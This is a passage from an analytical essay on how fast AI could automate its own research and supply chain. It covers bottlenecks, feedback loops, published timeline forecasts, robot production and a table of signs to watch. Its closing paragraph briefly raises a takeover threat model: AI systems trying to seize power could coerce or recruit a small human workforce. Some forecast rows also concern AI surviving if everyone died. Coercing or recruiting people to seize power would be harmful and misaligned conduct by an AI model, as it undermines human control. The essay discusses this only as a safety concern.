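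Binder's calculation holds up better against Lee's worry about repairs. He finds that growth would hardly slow if robots cost ten times as much. Robots that wore out ten times as fast would be roughly no worse for the economy, although the time lost to breakdowns would still matter.

### Would the slowest input hold everything back?

In reply to the worry about jobs that machines can't do, Binder supposes that people still have to do one task in 20. Workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, so output could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. If output doubled every year, that would leave a little over four years to automate the last task. The reply works if the freed workers can learn the task, but it is much less convincing if the task is adjusting a chip-making machine and only a few thousand people know how.

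The tables can also hide shortages. They list only 402 industries, so each one covers many products, and an industry may have plenty of capacity on average while one essential product is scarce. For example, Nvidia can't complete a rack without its HBM4 memory, however many other memory chips the industry makes.

Bottlenecks limit research in a similar way. Suppose two programs each use half of the computing power for training an AI model. If AI cut one program's use to zero but couldn't improve the other, overall efficiency would only double. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) therefore predicts that AI will cause "growth spurts" that may stop when the part it can't improve takes up most of the resources.

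Eth and Davidson think AI could get around two such bottlenecks, computing power and training time. More efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, and researchers can use small experiments to predict the results of large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. If the first training run took two months and each later run took 10% less time than the last, any number of runs would fit into 20 months. But companies would have to use some of their efficiency gains to shorten runs instead of improving models, which would weaken the loop.

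In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough. One simulation automates all software research and only 5% of work in other sectors. Growth becomes infinite within six years, so the model's assumptions must fail before then. The feedback loop is stronger in this model because higher output also pays for more research.

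Raw materials are a less serious obstacle, at least for the first few doublings. Forethought adds that innovation has historically more than made up for scarcer materials. Politics may make energy harder to expand. Cunningham and colleagues cite at least 20 American data-centre projects that local opposition stopped in the first three months of 2026. Binder expects regulation to slow growth but not stop it, because the profits would tempt some state or country to allow the machines.

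Diminishing returns to research are a serious objection to the software loop, but they matter less for Binder's loop because the economy he describes grows using 2017 technology.

### Evidence that AI is speeding itself up

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure whether the software loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. They ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing. It would if the product of three numbers were greater than 1:

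- how much algorithms improve with more research effort
- how much research effort increases with more capable AI
- how much more capable AI becomes with better algorithms

Capability here is measured with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both roughly tripled each year, so each doubling of research effort has come with about one doubling of efficiency. Doubling efficiency raises the ECI by about 4.5 points. To keep up the pace, those 4.5 points would have to roughly double research effort, which means each point would have to raise it by about 15%.

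The actual gain seems to be smaller. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity. If AI went from having no effect on research productivity to quadrupling it over those 16 points, productivity rose by about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

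The conclusion is sensitive to the assumptions, however. They also cite a much higher estimate of progress in algorithms, tenfold a year, and an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of developing models. Changing one assumption at a time gives:

| Assumption | Gain needed per ECI point | Actual gain per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues' own figures | 15% | 9% |
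| Algorithms improve tenfold a year | 7% | 9% |
| People's work is a third of research effort | 15% | 3% |

The second row would mean the loop is already strong enough, and the third would mean it is far too weak. In a July 2026 note for METR, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Newer figures suggest that the loop is strengthening. Anthropic's staff later estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. If people's work is a third of research effort, that gain raises the total by a factor of only about 2.3. This is fairly close to METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, although more staff and computing power could explain part of that increase. Anthropic itself has found no sustained doubling of its research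 pace due to AI.

Spending has risen much faster. The median OpenAI researcher spent almost nothing a day on coding agents in February 2026 and about $600 a day by late August, according to a chart described by Willison (2026). This shows how much OpenAI values the agents, but spending is an input and doesn't measure how much research sped up. If research didn't speed up in proportion, the return on research effort fell, and AI would have to contribute even more to sustain the loop.

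Even a strong software loop might not speed up hardware design. Cunningham and colleagues think progress will more likely accelerate first in narrow abilities, such as improving algorithms, where results are easy to check. AI could then get much better at AI research without getting much better at designing gearboxes. They add that a narrow system might discover how to learn from very little data, the breakthrough Cotra's argument requires.

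There is much less evidence for the other two loops. On the assumptions used earlier, AI may have made Jalapeño's development 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast, and OpenAI can use the chip to run the models that help design its successor. This is a chip technology loop, but it has barely completed one cycle, and people still do much of the work. The production loop hasn't started, since people still build the chip factories and few humanoid robots do factory work of any kind.

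## When the steps might be reached

Published dates for very powerful AI run from 2027 to the 2070s, partly because forecasters are predicting different events. Cotra told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, about a conference panel she had joined. The moderator asked whether AI that can do everything people can do was more likely than not by 2030, and seven or eight of about ten panellists raised their hands. Eight also thought that AI would create more jobs than it destroyed over the following ten years. When Cotra asked how these answers fit together, the panellists fell back on a much weaker definition of such AI.

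The main forecasts give dates for either AI that can do AI research or AI that can run its own supply chain. Most of the hardware premises fall somewhere between those two milestones, and the forecasts don't give separate dates for chip design or robot design.

### Events, dates and conditions

The newest forecasts are in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which the AI Futures Project published on 10 November. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, had predicted a later date in a July interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published. Greenblatt's forecasts for Redwood Research are from March. The Forecasting Research Institute questioned a panel of experts in April and May for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

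| Forecaster and date | Event | Forecast | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | A company would rather have only AI researchers than only the world's best human ones | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 | The same |
| Kokotajlo, July 2026 | Full automation of AI research | Median end of 2028 | Not stated |
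| Halstead, August 2026 | Automated coder | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 | AI advances as fast as is technically feasible |
| Cotra, early 2026 | Parity in AI research | Median early 2030 | Not stated |
| Cotra, early 2026 | Parity in AI production | Median mid-2032 | Not stated |
| Greenblatt, March 2026 | Parity in AI research | Median early 2031 | No aggressive policy to slow AI |
| Greenblatt, March 2026 | Parity in AI production and in war | Median late 2034 | The same |
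| Cotra, January 2026 | AI could keep multiplying if everyone died | More likely than not by early 2036 | Not stated |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | AI beats 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050 | It happens before 2100 (80% likely) |
| Lee, 2026 | AI could keep multiplying if everyone died | Under 10% within 20 years, median 50 years | Not stated |

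The institute's experts in effect give their event about a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%). Lifland and colleagues give similar odds to a somewhat harder event before 2028. The experts answered before METR reported on Anthropic's research in November and, unlike Lifland and colleagues, didn't assume that nobody would slow AI down. Neither difference seems large enough to explain the 22-year gap between the forecasts.

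### Cotra's six milestones

Cotra gets six milestones by applying her three degrees of automation (adequacy, parity and supremacy) to two fields. One is AI research. The other is AI production, meaning the chips, factories, power plants and everything else needed to make and run AI systems. In Planned Obsolescence, she expects them in this order:

| Milestone | Expected timing |
|---|---|
| Research adequacy | Within a couple of years, and possibly already passed |
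| Research parity | Another couple of years |
| Research supremacy | Within another year |
| Production adequacy, then parity, then supremacy | As fast as companies can deploy AI widely and make enough actuators |

Her medians for research parity and production parity are about two and a half years apart, but the wait between them could well be shorter. Greenblatt explains why with an example in which each of two steps has a 60% chance of taking two years and a 40% chance of taking ten. The median for the first milestone is two years. There is only a 36% chance that both steps take two years, so the median for the second milestone is 12 years. The medians are ten years apart, although the second step most likely takes two. In Greenblatt's own forecast, the medians for research parity and for AI that beats top experts are about 3.5 years apart, but he expects a wait of only about 1.75 years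 if research parity arrives before 2035.

Production parity doesn't guarantee that AI could survive without people. An automated supply chain might make some chips by itself, but not enough to replace those that wear out. This may be why Cotra, in her debate with Lee, called self-sufficient AI a "10-year 50% forecast", which is more cautious than a mid-2032 median for production parity would suggest. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay deployment within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the abilities exist.

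Lee thinks there is a 10–20% chance that self-sufficient AI will never arrive. His median is 50 years, and he allows 10 to 20 years between a good prototype and mass production, which leaves 30 to 40 years. This is approximate because medians don't subtract exactly, as Greenblatt's point shows. Still, most of Lee's delay seems to come from getting a good enough robot, or from the scattered jobs that robots still couldn't do, and less of it from building robot factories.

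### The move to 2027

The AI Futures Project has changed its dates several times in a year. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August the group added a method based on coding uplift, the number of times faster that AI makes software engineers. The AI Futures Project assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

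log₂(19) ≈ 4.25 doublings,

or about 21 months. That gives May 2028. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested a doubling time closer to three and a half months, which would give November 2027.

Kokotajlo's group also compared events with *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario it had published in 2025 of how AI might develop. By August 2026 it judged that events were moving at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. At 75%, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027.

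In November METR published its report on Anthropic's roughly doubled pace and attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-fold speedup from AI alone. In August, even the group's most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance to a speedup that large by November. They then estimated the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher in several ways:

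| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| The group's full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold speedup | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent growth of AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the rise in research speedup for each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's ratings of how automated its tasks are | Late 2027 |
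| Extending the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The methods rely heavily on information from one company, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. If METR has overestimated the speedup, or Anthropic's staff have overestimated their gains, several of these dates will move later together. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement), explains that METR ruled out extra computing power as the cause of the speedup. But Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80%, and one sceptic of rapid self-improvement said the published version "is missing too much", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

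Others have shortened their forecasts. Christiano (2026), who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board but speaks for himself, expects much faster gains within a year or two in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. That describes where a trend would lead, and her median dates for the milestones predate METR's report. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and warns against treating full superintelligence that year as the baseline. His position seems the most reasonable of these, given how much depends on redacted evidence.

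Even if a superhuman AI researcher arrived in 2027, the dates of the hardware steps would still be uncertain. In August the AI Futures Project's model left out automated hardware research, although Lifland and Halstead adjusted their own forecasts for it. Manufacturing also adds a delay. If an AI that could do all white-collar work finished a chip design in January 2028, and the chip followed the same schedule as Nvidia's Rubin, customers would get it around January 2029.

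### How soon there could be enough robots

Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, give conditional dates for robot production. Their April report for Epoch AI supposes that robots become able to do most manual work and that demand jumps at the end of 2027. It also assumes that ordinary engineers and managers run the expansion. By the end of 2030, the world could then be making humanoid robots at these annual rates:

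| Humanoid robots a year | Denain and Rivière's judgement |
|---|---|
| 1.5–3 million | Clearly achievable |
| 5–10 million | Plausible if suppliers expand aggressively and factories open on time |
| More than 15 million | Only if things go unusually well |

The first delay is building factories, which takes six to nine months in China when funding is not a constraint and usually two years or more elsewhere. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into a slow, strong one. Current production would supply only about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if robot makers bought all of it. Robots with elaborate hands could each need three times as many reducers.

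If output doubled every year after 2030, the world would have made 100 million robots by early 2036 if it started at 2 million a year, or by late 2033 if it started at 10 million. A fivefold difference in initial output therefore moves the date by only a little over two years, whereas each year's delay in getting a useful robot moves it by a full year. Denain and Rivière assume that useful robots arrive and don't forecast when.

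Both cases take six to eight years from the jump in demand, which is also faster than Lee's 10 to 20 years from prototype to mass production. But their totals include all robots made, even those that have since broken down.

### Which premises the two sides doubt

Cotra and Lee don't disagree much about the early premises. In their debate, Cotra recalled Lee saying he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary cognitive abilities within ten years. His doubts are about robot bodies, repair and unwritten know-how, which belong mainly to premises 7 and 8. Cotra expects better AI to solve more of these problems than Lee expects. She also gives more weight to a route without humanoids, in which superintelligent systems direct laboratory work and develop tiny machines based partly on biology. Lee thinks such a new approach could take decades to develop.

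Other sceptics dispute the earlier premises. Naam doubts premise 1 because agents are far less dependable on real work than forecasters assume. Reed doubts the claim in premise 2 that skill at coding will transfer to other fields, at least without practice in the real economy. If either is right, Cotra's dates are too early even with good robot bodies.

The fast forecasts rely on the record of software, where recent forecasting errors have been fairly small and in both directions. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be under 40 hours. Within two months, METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) already considered her forecast much too conservative. *AI 2027*, by contrast, predicted somewhat faster progress than occurred.

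Lee relies on the slow spread of self-driving cars and delivery robots, which is good evidence about premise 8 but weak evidence about whether AI can design a chip. Some robots spread faster. Denain and Rivière estimate that output of four-legged robots has been doubling every ten months, while output of robot arms takes about eight years to double. In the Second World War, the annual growth of American fighter plane production rose from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold, although the government could redirect whole industries.

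Cotra told 80,000 Hours that people are similarly split over economic history. Those who expect slow change point out that growth in the leading economies stayed at about 2% a year through electricity, television and computers. Those who expect fast change look further back, to growth of perhaps 0.1% a year in 3000 BC, and conclude that 2% is no natural limit. Each side can also explain away the other's arguments. The slow side says people always overlook bottlenecks, and the fast side says the bottlenecks people name turn out to be too weak to hold growth at 2%.

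### Combining the steps

Suppose a forecaster gives each of five steps an 80% chance. If the steps are independent, the chance that all five succeed is 0.8⁵, or 33%.

Now suppose there is an even chance of two kinds of world. In a favourable world each step has a 98% chance, and in an unfavourable one each has 62%. Each step still has an 80% chance overall, but the chance that all five succeed is

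0.5 × 0.98⁵ + 0.5 × 0.62⁵ ≈ 50%.

The total is higher because success at one step is evidence that the others will succeed too. After the first step succeeds, the chance of the second rises from 80% to 84%. After four successes, the chance of the fifth is 93%. If the first step fails, the chance of the second falls to 64%. A forecaster can still multiply, but has to use the chance of each step given that the earlier ones have succeeded. In principle, the combined chance of five steps at 80% each could be anywhere from zero, if every possible outcome included exactly one failure, to 80%, if all five succeeded or failed together.

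Several causes could link the premises in this way. A method of learning from very little data would help with chip layout, gears and robot hands alike, and more accurate simulators would help with most kinds of design. A government ban on training stronger models would delay nearly everything. But bearings wear out at the same rate however good AI is at programming, so the link between software and endurance testing is probably much weaker than the link between chip logic and chip layout.

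Alternative routes raise the overall chance further. Suppose that, in the two-world example, a second route to the same goal has a 20% chance of working, independent of everything else. The overall chance then rises from 50% to 60%. If the second route also works better in the favourable world, with a 30% chance there and 10% in the other, the overall chance rises only to 56%. Training a system directly for chip design is one such route, because it avoids the first two premises, and specialised factory robots are another, because they avoid the need for humanoids.

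By the same arithmetic, moderate disagreements about single steps can produce a large disagreement about the whole. With five independent steps, an average chance of 87% per step gives an overall chance of 50%, while 63% per step gives 10%. These overall chances match Cotra's and Lee's forecasts, but Lee's covers twice as many years, so the gap between their views is wider than these figures suggest.

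### Signs to watch

A sign is useful if the two sides expect different results for it. Cotra and Lee named robot hands, robot production, repair costs and the number of people needed to run the AI supply chain. The other signs come from the evidence on each premise.

| Premise | Sign | Sooner if | Later if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Software | Length of real tasks that agents complete 80% of the time, 16 minutes at OpenAI by Naam's estimate | It reaches several hours | It stays in minutes while benchmark scores rise |
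| 2. Transfer to hardware | Examples a new model needs before it can apply a company's unpublished design rules | The number falls steeply | It hardly falls as AI research becomes more automated |
| 3 and 4. Chips | Share of AI-designed chips whose first version works | It is well above human teams' 5% | It is no better than theirs |
| 5 and 6. Parts and robots | Share of new designs that pass in simulation and then work when built, 66% in RoboBuilder | It rises on harder tasks and larger machines | Designs still need a redesign after each failure |
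| 7. Controllers | What robot hands can do under AI control and under human control | Both improve quickly | Both keep failing at work done by touch |
| 8. Building | Humanoid production, and the share of robots doing useful work | Factories buy them in large numbers | Most still go to shows, research and data collection |
| 8. Repair | Cost of repairs per hour of work | It falls as production grows | It stays high despite cheaper robots |
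| 9. Feedback | People needed to keep the AI supply chain running | The number falls while AI output grows | It stays at tens of millions |

Growth in robot production should be compared with a baseline, because production can easily grow fast from a small start. Denain and Rivière found that humanoid output was doubling every six months, which would mean about 64,000 robots in 2026. Given Counterpoint's count for the first nine months, reaching that total would take about 26,000 robots in the fourth quarter, up from about 16,000 in the third. Denain and Rivière expected growth to slow, with production reaching about 200,000 robots a year by the end of 2027. Meeting that forecast would be weak evidence for the fast view if most of the robots were still used for dancing.

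Lee and Cotra disagree about what a shortage of humanoids would mean. Lee treats humanoids as the main warning sign. If robotics advanced rapidly but companies made few humanoids, he would conclude that people still had an essential role. Rapid growth in cheap, reliable humanoids, even with poor hands, would persuade him that he was wrong. Cotra would accept specialised machines as progress if they took over more of the work.

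She would plot the quality of robot hands over time. If general-purpose robotics stagnated completely over the next couple of years, she would push back her dates for the robot route.

The number of people needed to run the AI supply chain is probably the best single measure for the full chain, because it includes the people still needed for the last 1% of each job, which Lee worries about. Nobody has a good figure for it yet. Cotra thinks a fall from a million people to a few thousand would already matter for safety, because AI systems trying to seize power could coerce or recruit a group that small.
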